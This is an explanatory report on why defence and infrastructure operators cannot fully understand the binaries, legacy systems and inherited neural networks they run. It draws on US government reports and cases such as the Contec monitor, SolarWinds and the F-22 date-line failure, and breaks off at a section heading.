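# Software its operators cannot understand: legacy binaries, decompilation and inherited neural networks

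## What does it mean to understand software, and what do a binary and a weight file leave out?

Software understanding means analysing a program itself to establish what it can do in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. US government agencies and laboratories use the term when discussing a practical problem, which is that armed forces, hospitals and electricity companies depend on programs they did not write and cannot read. Some are decades old and their source code is lost. Others came from vendors that delivered only the finished product. A growing number contain neural networks, whose behaviour no programmer wrote down.

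### From source code to binary

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C that other programmers can read. A processor cannot execute this text directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, numbers that the processor treats as instructions to load a value, add, compare, or jump to another part of the program. The resulting file is a binary. *Software Understanding for National Security (SUNS) Technical Research, Development, and Engineering Roadmap* (Ghormley, Amon and colleagues, 2024) uses the word slightly more loosely to include code that a second program interprets, such as Java bytecode. Vendors usually ship the binary without the source code.

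Suppose a programmer at a pump manufacturer writes a line meaning "if `days_since_service` is greater than 90, run `lock_pump`", with the comment "service contract, clause 4" beside it. In the compiled version, the processor loads a number from memory, compares it with 90 and, if it is larger, jumps to another address. Compilation removes the comment and the declaration of the number's type, which specified whether those bytes held a whole number, a fraction or part of some longer record. The names may survive, because compilers can leave a table of them in the file for debugging. Many vendors delete that table before release, producing a stripped binary in which `lock_pump` is only an address. An analyst can still work out that something happens above 90, but the file doesn't show whether the rule protects a bearing or enforces a contract.

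Ghormley and colleagues describe a binary as a stack of layers. Bits form bytes, bytes form instructions, instructions form basic blocks (runs of instructions that execute in sequence), and blocks form functions. An ordinary desktop or mobile program may have hundreds of thousands of functions. Compilation removes much of the information that would help a reader work out each layer from the one below, including types, the boundaries of data structures and the grammatical structure of the source. No mathematical method is guaranteed to recover this information, because an effectively infinite number of different source programs could have produced the same binary.

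Analysts therefore have to infer what the bytes mean. The twelve bytes 48 65 6C 6C 6F 20 57 6F 72 6C 64 21 are just numbers until someone guesses that they are text and reads them as "Hello World!". The value 6 denotes the TCP protocol in code that handles internet packets, but in code that drives a memory chip it can be the command to erase a 32-kilobyte block. Decompilation, which translates machine code back into readable code, automates many such guesses.

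### What a weight file holds

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or numbers that stand for pieces of text. In the simplest design, each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule replaces negative results with zero:

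output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant, which usually counts as a weight too. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and b = 1, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the output is 0. A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it produces while processing one input. Large language models add more elaborate operations, but most of their computation is still multiplication by weights.

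Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They typically start as random numbers. A training program runs the network on examples, scores the outputs with a formula for error (the loss, L), and calculates for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions the network can pick out vehicles in photographs or continue a paragraph, although no one has stated a rule for doing either.

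Training produces a weight file, which contains large tables of numbers and labels that record which layer each table belongs to. A network with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, fills sixteen gigabytes. A short description of the architecture gives the size and order of the layers, and an ordinary program reads the description and the weight file and does the arithmetic. The weight file does not include the training examples, the loss formula, the developer's test results or the reasons for choosing any of them. An organisation that deploys or adapts a network it did not train has an inherited model, and may have little more than this file.

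A stripped binary and an inherited model's weight file are incomplete in different ways. A compiler discards explanations that once existed, so someone analysing a binary is looking for something that a person wrote. But nobody ever wrote a line about tracks or turrets for a network that identifies vehicles, so even its developer, with every training example to hand, cannot look up why it labelled a particular photograph a tank.

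At the lowest level, though, a weight file is more transparent than a binary. Every weight has a known place in a known formula, whereas analysts of a binary may disagree over whether a stretch of bytes is code or text. The weights are hard to understand because there are billions of them and no agreed unit corresponds to a function in a program. Features and circuits are candidate units of meaning inside a network, but whether they can fill that role is a research question.

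### Verifying and discovering

Software understanding has two official definitions, and an operator could expect different things from each. One comes from *Closing the Software Understanding Gap*, published in January 2025 by four US bodies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the military research agency DARPA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's office for research and engineering. It defines software understanding as "constructing and assessing software-controlled systems to verify their functionality, safety, and security" across normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. The "gap" is between developers' ability to build software and their ability to analyse it, which the agencies attribute to decades of lopsided investment.

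The other definition comes from a March 2023 workshop of government specialists. Sandia National Laboratories' *SUNS 2023 Executive FAQ* (2023) defines the practice as "discovering the behavior of software by analyzing the software artifact itself", rather than trusting documentation or the developer's word or working methods.

The difference lies in the verbs "verify" and "discover". Suppose an industrial plant has a rule that two particular valves must never be open at the same time. To verify the rule, an engineer has to show that no input, sequence of inputs or fault can open both. To discover a violation, an analyst needs to find only one way to open both, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the rule holds. The workshop's organisers wrote that, unless a developer designed the software for analysis, the techniques are "extremely limited in their ability to prove that certain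 behaviors are absent", and that mission owners should expect weaker answers than formal methods (mathematical proof about programs) would give. The 2025 definition also covers construction, when a developer can still choose a language and structure that make proof feasible, which the owner of a finished binary cannot do.

It is hard to prove that a program never does something, partly because it has so many possible inputs. Ghormley, Amon and colleagues (2025), in *The National Need for Software Understanding*, give the example of a login screen that rejects both "Aardvark" and "Zythophile". It may still accept a word alphabetically between them, since that word could be the password. An input of only 40 bits has more than a trillion possible values, and most programs also store information from earlier inputs, so the order of events matters.

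Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, also sets a theoretical limit by establishing that no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, and Ghormley and colleagues point to successes in the automotive, aviation and space industries. People often take the theorem to mean that such questions are hopeless, but it is fairer to say that they can seldom be answered.

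How much an operator loses by settling for discovery depends on the job. Someone screening files for malware can reject a program after finding a single malicious function. An engineer certifying a weapon or a protective relay needs to find every relevant behaviour, because missing one can defeat the purpose. That engineer wants what the 2025 definition describes but, for most existing software, can get only what the 2023 definition describes. SoS-VO's later *SUNS Partnership Forum FAQ*, written for a 2025 meeting of government, industry and academia, allows for both. It states the aim as being to "verify or characterize" a system, either during design or after the fact.

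The definitions also differ on neural networks. The 2023 workshop excluded machine-learning systems as objects of study because other research communities already covered them. The four agencies include AI systems in the software that owners should be able to question, so in principle the same demand now applies to an inherited model as to a flight computer.

### Mission questions

Ghormley and colleagues consider software understood when there is enough technical evidence to answer a given mission question, their term for a high-level but specific question that an operator asks about the software's behaviour. Many of their seventeen examples have little to do with security flaws in the usual sense. Here are five of them, with what answering each would involve for a binary and for a network.

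| Mission question | Asked of a binary | Asked of a neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a remote user disable a critical function? | Find the code that handles incoming messages and trace whether any message shuts the function down. | Ask whether any input an outsider can supply, such as a phrase or a marking on a vehicle, makes the output useless. |
| Is any behaviour tied to dates or times? | Find where the program reads the clock and what it compares the result with. | The network has no clock of its own. A date can matter only through the input, as a timestamp or as a hint in the text. |
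| Is any behaviour tied to places? | Find every use of position data. | An image network can react to terrain or road markings without ever receiving coordinates. |
| Does the software "phone home", and to what? | Look for network calls and for addresses in the file. | Weights cannot open a connection. The program around them can, sometimes in response to the network's output. |
| Which sensors determine an actuator's action? | Trace backwards from the command that moves the actuator. | Usually all the connected ones, to some degree. The useful question is how much each matters, and when. |

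For a binary, each question suggests somewhere to start looking, such as a clock reading or a network call. The search can still fail, especially if someone has disguised the code, but an analyst knows what would count as a find. For a network, the operator has to restate the question as one about a set of inputs, and that set may have no clear edge. "Every input that suggests the year is 2027" could include a dateline, a mention of an election or a new model of car. (Some file formats for weights can also carry ordinary program code. That part needs the same scrutiny as any binary.)

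The question about places can matter in practice. In 2007, CISA recounts, twelve F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan crossed the International Date Line and an on-board computer crashed, taking down navigation, fuel and communication systems. It would have been useful to know before take-off whether anything in the software depended on the aircraft's location.

### Four kinds of knowledge

An operator can know what a program's parts are, what it does on tested inputs, what it could do, and why its makers built it that way. People tend to confuse these kinds of knowledge, and a 2025 case shows how much they can differ. It involved the CMS8000, a bedside patient monitor made by the Chinese company Contec and used in American and European hospitals.

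After an outside researcher passed on some odd network traffic, CISA analysts examined three versions of the firmware, or embedded software, of the Contec CMS8000 monitor. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a function they found that switches on the network connection, attaches a shared folder from a fixed internet address, checks that a certain file exists there and copies the folder's contents over the monitor's own programs. In the decompiled code, the result of a function named `write_cmd` is stored in a variable named `local_14`. The name `write_cmd` apparently survived compilation, while `local_14` looks like a decompiler's placeholder for a name that was lost. This knowledge of the parts was enough to follow the function line by line.

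To test how the monitor behaved, the analysts built a simulated network, invented a patient, and attached a blood-pressure cuff, an oxygen sensor and heart electrodes. On start-up, the monitor connected to the simulated address and began sending the patient's data. The analysts also saw the monitor try to contact the real address, but they never saw any communication take place.

Their most serious finding came from reading the code. The function copies whatever it finds without checking where it came from, so CISA concluded that whoever operates that address could potentially take full control of the device. Contec's attempted fix shows why reading the code mattered. A later version no longer switched the network on at start-up, and a tester who checked for that would have passed it. But that version still contained the function, which switches the network on itself.

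The experts disagreed about the reason for all this. CISA thought the function was very unlikely to be an update mechanism, since it checks no signatures and records no versions, and noted that the address belonged to a university. Researchers at the security company Claroty extracted the firmware from a monitor they had bought and found the same sequence of steps. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concluded that it was most likely an insecure design with no malicious intent. The main evidence came from outside the binary, in Contec's manual, which prints the address and tells hospitals to assign it to their own central server. A secret channel would be unlikely to use a published address, though the manual doesn't rule one out. Both CISA and Claroty wanted hospitals to cut the monitor off from the outside address, but Claroty argued that the absence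 of malicious intent changes how urgently a hospital should act.

The operator of a neural network has a complete list of its parts from the first day, but can learn almost nothing from it about how the network works. The network's behaviour is often easy to test, since an operator can run a million photographs through it without simulating the place where it will be used. Those tests still leave it uncertain what the network would do with other photographs. A developer has reasons for choosing the training data and the loss, but nobody has a reason for any single weight. If a vehicle-spotting network fails in snow, the cause may be that its training photographs came from a desert, and the weight file doesn't include those photographs.

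## Why do defence and infrastructure operators lose understanding of the software they run?

The first computer programmers understood their programs, partly because the machines could run only small ones. ENIAC, which the US Army commissioned in the 1940s, could store twenty ten-digit numbers. Reprogramming it meant rewiring it, which could take a team two days, so its users first simplified each calculation as much as they could. Ghormley and colleagues trace how government lost this understanding of its software over the following eighty years, and argue that the decisions that led to the loss were reasonable when officials made them.

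### Buying instead of building

In 1972 the computer security specialist James Anderson studied for the US Air Force how people with different security clearances might safely share one computer. Anderson, quoted by Ghormley and colleagues, wrote that most commercial systems had flaws that would let a hostile programmer take control, and that nobody could certify that a manufacturer had not inserted a "trap door", or hidden way in. The danger seemed limited at the time because few people had the programming access an attacker needed.

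By the 1980s hardware was getting cheaper much faster than software. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, looked for ways to close this gap in his 1986 paper *No Silver Bullet*. The first promising one he listed was to buy software instead of writing it. He argued that a finished product would always cost less than a new program because many customers share its development cost.

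An agency that commissions a program can require the source code and design documents in the contract, and can question the programmers. If it buys an off-the-shelf product instead, it usually gets only a binary and a licence to run it.

Brooks's advice became Pentagon policy on 29 June 1994, when Defense Secretary William Perry told the department to turn from military specifications to commercial standards. The order covered equipment of all kinds, and its supporters expected it to cut costs and improve reliability. This was reasonable, because thousands of customers will run into a product's ordinary faults and complain about them. But their experience is little help in predicting how the product will perform on a military mission. An office that uses a mapping program, for example, will never discover how it behaves on a ship when an enemy is jamming the satellite signal.

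The assumption that few people could exploit a flaw did not hold for much longer. In 1996 an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack* explained how to use a common programming mistake to take control of a machine, and the spread of the internet gave many more people the chance to try. By then the Pentagon had committed to commercial products. Ghormley and colleagues don't expect the market to provide the depth of analysis that a weapon or a power grid needs, because ordinary customers will never pay for it.

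### When the people and the records go

Software that an organisation wrote for itself can become just as opaque. The computer scientist Peter Naur explained why in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He thought the main product of programming was the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory of it. Someone who has this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to its real-world task, why it was written that way, and where a new requirement would fit.

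Naur's main example was a compiler that a second team wanted to extend to handle a slightly larger language. The second team had the full source code, extensive documentation and advice from the original team, but kept proposing patches that bypassed facilities already in the design. Each time, the original team spotted the problem and could suggest a simple change that used the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the original team's help, the original structure was still visible, but the new programmers' additions had made it ineffective. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documents alone.

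One compiler is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, and operators rarely need the whole theory of a program. An analyst can find out whether a program reads the clock without knowing why its programmers wanted the time. Losing the theory matters more when someone has to change the program safely or decide whether an odd behaviour is deliberate.

The US government depends on a shrinking group of people to maintain some of its old software. For *Information Technology* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name the three old systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the resulting 69 on sixteen attributes, including age, vendor support and programming language, and identified the worst eleven. Eight of those use outdated languages. The Treasury's two, aged 59 and 51, run on COBOL, a business language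 from around 1960, and assembly code, a text form of machine instructions. Fewer and fewer people can maintain code in either. The Defense Department's system is 60 years old, and the department has no plan to modernise it.

GAO measured how obsolete systems are, not how well their operators understand them. Operators may understand a 60-year-old program with three expert maintainers better than a new product whose code none of their staff has read. But those maintainers will retire. CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise why legacy IT reform will succeed or fail* reports that staff are leaving faster than agencies can replace them and that system documentation is often incomplete, outdated or missing. CGI is a contractor that sells modernisation work, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, though GAO also found that agencies struggle to hire people with the old skills.

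Nobody knows how many such systems there are. The White House budget office doesn't require agencies to report which of their systems are old, and agencies define "legacy" differently. The Defense Department applies the word to systems it will retire within three years, so a system with no retirement date doesn't count, however old it is. Siefken and Fadel (2026) reported in November, in *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official*, that some federal systems still in use date to the moon landing.

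Source code can disappear too, and an organisation may not notice until it has to change something. In November 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Equation Editor, an Office component written by another company and dating from 2000. Researchers at ACROS Security compared the old and new files and found the functions still at their old addresses. That almost never happens when a compiler rebuilds a program, so they concluded that someone had edited the machine code by hand. Missing source code would explain the manual edit, but the patch alone doesn't prove that the source was missing.

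### Other people's components

A vendor that has kept all its own source code may still not understand its product, because other people wrote much of the code in it. Programmers build on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, and those libraries often depend on others. In December 2021 security researchers disclosed that attackers could misuse a feature of Log4j, a free library for recording what a program does. Ghormley and colleagues put the number of applications that acquired the flaw by using Log4j at about 200,000.

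Buyers know even less. CISA and its partner agencies noted in a joint 2025 report that vendors often describe components vaguely or omit them, and that evaluators then skip critical items because they don't know those items are there. The application also runs on top of an operating system and the hardware's firmware, and whether a pump can stop unexpectedly depends on all three.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that even someone with every line of source code could miss a backdoor. He had altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret way past the password check. The compiler also added this alteration to any new copy of itself that it compiled. Thompson could then delete the alteration from the compiler's source code, leaving no trace of the backdoor in the source of either program. For this reason, Ghormley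 and colleagues want analysts to examine the binary that will run, even when a vendor is willing to share the source.

### Updates

Even if an operator manages to have a product analysed, the vendor will probably soon replace the analysed version. The public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities recorded 321 in 1999 and more than 25,000 in 2022, and vendors respond with frequent patches, many of which install automatically in the background.

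Ghormley and colleagues reproduce a real request from a government official who wanted several connected commercial applications checked for vulnerabilities, malware and backdoors before installation, with a deadline of less than a week. A full assessment would typically take several experts more than a year, and even then they could not guarantee that the software was free of vulnerabilities. If the vendors issued monthly updates, the assessed versions would be a dozen releases old by the time the report was finished.

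Operators can't safely refuse updates, because attackers know about flaws in old versions, but installing updates is also risky. In 2017 the Russian military hid malicious code, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. The code spread around the world within hours and caused more than $10 billion of damage. None of the companies it hit had been able to analyse the update before installing it.

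An update can change how a program behaves without changing the program itself. *Software Understanding for National Security SUNS Partnership Forum 2025 (SPF-25) Report* (Ghormley and Harrison, 2025) describes the outage of July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a new configuration file. The file triggered an old, undiscovered bug in software already running on their machines, and the crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency services. An analyst who had tested the program on every earlier configuration file could have missed the bug.

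### Secrecy and the law

Vendors protect their source code from competitors, and defence customers protect the details of their missions. As a result, customers can't read the code, and vendors often don't know what customers need to find out about it. Asking the vendor risks revealing mission details. For example, a customer who asks whether guidance software behaves differently over a particular coastline reveals that the coastline matters. Ghormley and colleagues see this as a reason for operators to have their own means of analysis, so that they don't have to disclose their questions.

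An operator who tries to read the binary may run into legal trouble. CISA and its partners wrote that legal and policy obstacles prevent owners from deeply understanding the software they depend on, but named no particular law. Licence terms are one likely obstacle, because many forbid reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished product operates. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a US federal appeals court enforced such a term even though it prohibited more than copyright law does. Another likely obstacle is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which generally prohibits breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted work, including software.

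The 1998 act has exceptions for authorised government security work, testing with the system owner's permission, and some analysis to make programs work together. Later exemptions protect much good-faith security research. The exception for government work gives a defence agency more freedom under the act than a hospital or an electricity company with the same device. None of them can assume that the exceptions override a licence it has accepted.

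The four agencies worry that rival governments face fewer such limits. Russia has demanded to see details of Western companies' software as a condition of access to its market. China requires a state security review of software that might affect national security. According to the agencies, rivals now know some software better than American test teams do. That is plausible, but a right to look at source code doesn't show that anyone has understood it. Naur's second team had full documentation and could consult the program's authors, yet still did not fully understand the program.

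### Code that no one has read

When staff leave or a vendor withholds its source code, the operator loses access to an understanding that somebody once had. If AI wrote the code, perhaps nobody has ever understood it. A programmer can describe what a function should do, accept what the AI produces and check only that it seems to work. The program can then be in service before anyone has what Naur called a theory of it.

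Ghormley and Harrison call AI-generated code the latest innovation to widen the software understanding gap, but they give no measurements. Ghormley and colleagues cite research that found vulnerabilities in code from AI assistants. Human programmers write vulnerabilities too, and this evidence about code quality doesn't settle whether the people responsible for the code know what it does.

One small trial comes closer. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, working with the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 mostly junior programmers tasks that required an unfamiliar code library, and let only some of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those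 who only had it write the code.

The quiz tested knowledge of the library, and experienced engineers working on a familiar system might lose less understanding. But these programmers had produced the code themselves a few minutes earlier. A power station operator who receives code years later, as a binary inside someone else's product, starts with much less understanding of it. AI can also help people read code, so its overall effect could be to widen or narrow the gap.

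### Learned helplessness

Operators may stop asking questions about their software if they never get answers. Ghormley and colleagues call this "learned helplessness", a term from experiments in the 1960s in which animals that could not escape electric shocks later failed to escape even when they could. They say officials have learned to lower their expectations and trim their mission questions to fit the available tools. Their examples of questions that operators already ask support this, because each matches an existing product or routine check, such as antivirus scanning.

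Ghormley and Harrison illustrate the substitution with a hypothetical port. Its managers want to know whether the software in a crane contains a hidden kill switch, but they end up asking whether the supplier certifies its development practices or whether a scan finds known malicious code.

Neither work includes a survey of operators, so it is hard to tell how common the habit is. The official with the one-week deadline had not trimmed the question. Someone with a fixed budget may also be right to spend it on a question that an analyst can answer. The harm comes when people forget the original question and file a clean scan as evidence that the crane has no kill switch. Trimming also hides demand, because if no one asks about kill switches, whoever controls the research budget sees little reason to pay for a tool that could find them.

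### What the experts blamed

Specialists at the March 2023 workshop answered straw polls on what was holding the field back. Of the 21 who answered the main question, 17 blamed non-technical obstacles more than technical ones. Eighteen of 23 guessed that capability would improve at least tenfold within ten years if those obstacles disappeared. Twenty-five of 26 thought the field needed at least ten times its current funding, and nine of them favoured a hundredfold increase.

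The participants drafted the questions quickly and voted on them in a single afternoon, and the organisers acknowledge that the process was informal and not scientifically rigorous. The polls did not define a tenfold improvement, which could mean faster answers, more kinds of question or more programs covered. The people who voted for more money also work in the field that would receive it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Synopsis of the March 2023 Software Understanding for National Security (SUNS) Workshop* (2023) reports that admission to the closed sessions required at least five years' hands-on experience of building software analysis tools. Sandia, which ran the workshop, could also benefit.

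The respondents' answers about their own experience deserve more weight than their forecasts. Of the 27 respondents, 25 admitted making bad design choices in their tools because they had to deliver short-term results. Twenty had stopped a project when the money ran out and were at least somewhat confident that they could have achieved much more with more time. Ten had waited at least six months for permission to share a tool or a result, and the other 17 were still waiting after more than six months.

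These answers describe how even a well-funded field could make slow progress. An agency pays for a tool that answers one question about one program. The developers build it in a hurry and then can't pass it on, so the next agency pays another team to start almost from nothing. Only two of the 25 experts thought that undecidability, the kind of limit that Rice's theorem sets, would prevent significant progress. But the experts' confidence that money and organisation would remove most of the difficulty is untested.

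### What the government has done since January 2025

In their joint report, the four agencies asked for changes to procurement rules, the law and research funding. The report was presented to industry and academia at a forum in March 2025. Participants broadly agreed that the problem was national in scale, and several wanted a new DARPA programme for it. Ghormley and Harrison noted that participants felt the absence of government in the discussions, particularly on how agencies buy software.

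Also in March 2025, the Pentagon's leaders ordered an overhaul of software purchasing that made streamlined routes, including one for commercial products, the default. Ghormley and colleagues consider software understanding critical to this overhaul. But if the department buys software faster without also analysing it faster, the gap in understanding will grow.

CISA followed up later that year with *Tackling the National Gap in Software Understanding*, in which Butera and Lai wrote that the agency jointly leads a government-wide effort to close the gap. They asked manufacturers to design software so that outsiders can analyse the finished product as well as its source code, which would leave future operators with less guesswork. They also invited analysts and operators to help set research priorities. They announced no budget or deadline, and their request to manufacturers does not help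 operators understand software already in service.

Agencies have been slow to modernise old systems. By February 2025 they had finished modernising three of the ten systems that GAO listed in 2019 as most in need of it. For nearly a decade GAO has urged the White House budget office to make agencies identify their old systems, without success. In July 2025 it asked Congress to consider requiring modernisation plans. A House bill in the 119th U.S. Congress, which sits until January 2027, would make each agency draw up an inventory and set out its steps for the next five years.

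In April 2026, NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap: Implications for NASA* applied the joint report to the agency's own work. NASA acknowledged that its growing use of commercial, open-source and vendor-supplied software increases its exposure, and described formal methods as "essential, not optional". It set no new requirements for its projects or suppliers.

None of these steps comes close to the spending the four agencies called for. They wrote that software needed levels of investment similar to those in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $11 billion for research on computer hardware and $39 billion in incentives for factories and equipment.

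## What do operators rely on when they cannot read their software, and is it enough?

Operators who cannot analyse a program still have to decide whether to use it. They test it, check who supplied it, ask what it contains and how the vendor made it, and try to limit the damage it could do. CISA and its partner agencies consider such measures useful but not sufficient for national security and critical infrastructure. Operators can use each measure to answer a mission question, but often not the one they most need answered.

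### Testing

A tester runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the requirements. This shows whether the program does what its operators bought it to do, in that environment and with those inputs. In a variant called fuzzing, the tester feeds in huge numbers of random or partly random inputs to see whether any crash the program. Neither method shows what the program would do with inputs the tester didn't try.

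Engineers in other fields can often infer how something will behave between the conditions they tested. If a bridge carries one tonne and ten tonnes, it will carry five, because stress changes smoothly with load. Software is discrete, so its behaviour can change completely from one input to the next. The pump program described earlier runs normally 30, 60 and 90 days after a service, then locks the pump on day 91. A tester who has never seen the service contract has no particular reason to try day 91.

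Slides by Ghormley and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which successful tests at 2 and 4 give no information about 3. Those tests can't make the result at 3 certain, but the example understates how useful testing is in practice. Programmers usually write code that treats large groups of inputs alike (the pump program has only two groups), so one test in each group is informative. However, a tester with only a stripped binary has to guess where the groups begin and end.

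Trying every input would remove the guesswork, but an input of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values.

| What the tester has to cover | Number of tests | Time at a million tests a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every 40-bit input | 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² | about 13 days |
| Every 64-bit input | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 585,000 years |
| Every pair of 40-bit inputs, one after the other | 2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 38 billion years |

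Sixty-four bits is only eight characters of plain text. The last row is for programs whose response also depends on the previous input.

Suppose that exactly one 40-bit input opens a backdoor. A million random tests have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it, but the danger in service can be much greater. Ghormley and colleagues explain that computers almost always respond in the same way to the same input in the same state, so an attacker who knows the bad input and can supply it succeeds every time. The same regularity helps defenders, who can reproduce a fault once they have found it and check that a fix works. The odds are a better guide to accidents, because if ordinary use resembles the tests, a fault that a million tests missed will probably be rare in use too.

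Ghormley and colleagues also argue that because fuzzing a tiny sample of inputs turns up crashes, the untested inputs would probably reveal many orders of magnitude more problems. That doesn't quite follow, since millions of crashing inputs can share one bug. More direct evidence that tests miss a lot comes from a government audit of weapons under development, quoted by CISA and its partners. It found that the Pentagon's testers routinely discovered mission-critical vulnerabilities but probably knew of only a fraction of the total.

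### Volkswagen and the F-22

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by exploiting their predictability. Its engine software monitored the steering-wheel angle, speed and driving time. When these matched a standard emissions test, the software kept the engine within the legal limits. On the road it let the engine exceed them to give the driver more performance, and emissions reached up to 40 times the legal maximum. Repeating the test would not have revealed this. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid $4.3 billion in penalties. Ghormley and colleagues point out that regulators needed to know whether the cars could exceed the limits under any conditions, but the procedure could show only whether they did so during one precisely defined test.

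Testing also exposed the fraud, however. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, measured emissions in ordinary driving, which Volkswagen's software did not recognise as a test. A realistic test that the vendor can't predict is therefore much better than a published one. But other triggers are harder to reproduce than ordinary driving. In March 2022 the developer of node-ipc, a free code library, added a function that overwrote files on computers located in Russia or Belarus, so testers elsewhere could have run it without seeing any damage.

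Software can fail after testing even when nobody has tried to deceive the testers, as the F-22's did in February 2007. On the aircraft's first overseas deployment, navigation failed on six of the twelve jets during a flight across the International Date Line, according to Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch*. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) reports that several pilots tried and failed to restart their systems, then returned to Hawaii with the help of their refuelling tankers. Engineers found the problem within hours and fixed it within days.

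The exact cause is uncertain. When FlightGlobal asked about the International Date Line, the Air Force confirmed only a navigation software problem. Time magazine reported that none of the 1.7 million lines of code on board handled crossing the line. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* attributed the failure to the change in longitude, not the change of date. On that route, 179.99° west and 180° east are about a kilometre apart. But if a program stores western longitudes as negative numbers, the value jumps from −179.99 to 180, and subtracting one from the other gives a journey almost all the way round the world. This may not be what happened, but it shows how a smooth flight can produce a sudden jump in the software's input.

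The fault had not appeared on earlier trips, including a deployment to Alaska mentioned in the Air Force's own account, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007). Colonel Tom Bergeson, whose wing flew the jets, told reporters that the real test comes only when "you really fly the airplane". But a simulated crossing on the ground might well have exposed the fault, because engineers routinely test software at boundary values and 180° is an obvious one for a navigation system. The F-22 case is good evidence that testers overlook conditions, but it does little to show that practical testing could not have found the fault.

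### Signatures, component lists and promises

Operators also look for evidence of where a program came from. To sign a program digitally, a vendor computes a short numerical fingerprint of the file and combines it with a private key. The operator uses the matching public key to check that the fingerprint still matches the file. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the key's holder signed it, but not what the file does or whether the holder was really the vendor. The slides by Ghormley and colleagues mention intruders who stole three encrypted signing certificates from the code-hosting company GitHub, and others who gained access to the hardware maker MSI's private keys for firmware.

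SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the system that compiled Orion. During compilation, their malware swapped a source file for a version containing a backdoor. SolarWinds unknowingly signed the result, so the intruders did not need to steal a signing key. The update went out in March 2020, and more than 18,000 customers installed it, including nine federal agencies. The backdoor stayed hidden until December. Checking the signature did not reveal it, because the file was exactly as SolarWinds had signed it. Ghormley and colleagues contrast this check with what customers needed to know, which was whether Orion could ever let a remote computer reach its privileged functions.

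A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists a product's components so that operators can check whether any of them has a known flaw. When researchers disclosed the Log4j flaw, an operator with complete lists could search them for the library's name instead of examining every product. But the flaw had been in Log4j for more than eight years by then, and before the disclosure, seeing the library's name on a list would not have alarmed anyone. Lists can also be wrong. Even an accurate one would probably not have helped Orion's customers, because the attackers had altered one of SolarWinds' own files rather than adding a suspicious new component.

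Attestation is a vendor's formal assurance about a product or the way it was developed. With it, operators know what the vendor has promised and whom they can hold responsible. But the assurance can be false, either because the vendor is lying, as Volkswagen did, or because it is mistaken. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a software-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients. In 1986 its technical support supervisor wrote that no malfunction could have caused the damage, and more patients died before the developers found out how the machine had caused it.

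The SolarWinds case shows that even a largely truthful security statement may be little help, because a vendor can evidently test its software as described and still ship a backdoor. Before the attack, SolarWinds had published a description of its security practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, sued in 2023, alleging that the company had misled investors. According to Tannenbaum and Rudawski's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025), the SEC later acknowledged that SolarWinds did carry out some of the practices it had described, including vulnerability testing, penetration testing and rules for complex passwords. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, describing the decision as an exercise of its discretion (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025), so no court decided whether the whole statement was accurate.

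Federal policy has recently moved away from compulsory paperwork. In 2022 the White House budget office set up a government-wide process for collecting attestations from software suppliers. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, withdrew it as "unproven and burdensome". Each agency now decides whether to ask for attestation forms or SBOMs. For agencies that want SBOMs, CISA revised its baseline for their contents in July 2026, as Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*. Vought may be right that the old process rewarded compliance over security, but he also accepts that agencies must rely on producers to make products secure, and he offers no new way to find out what a product can do.

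### Limiting the damage

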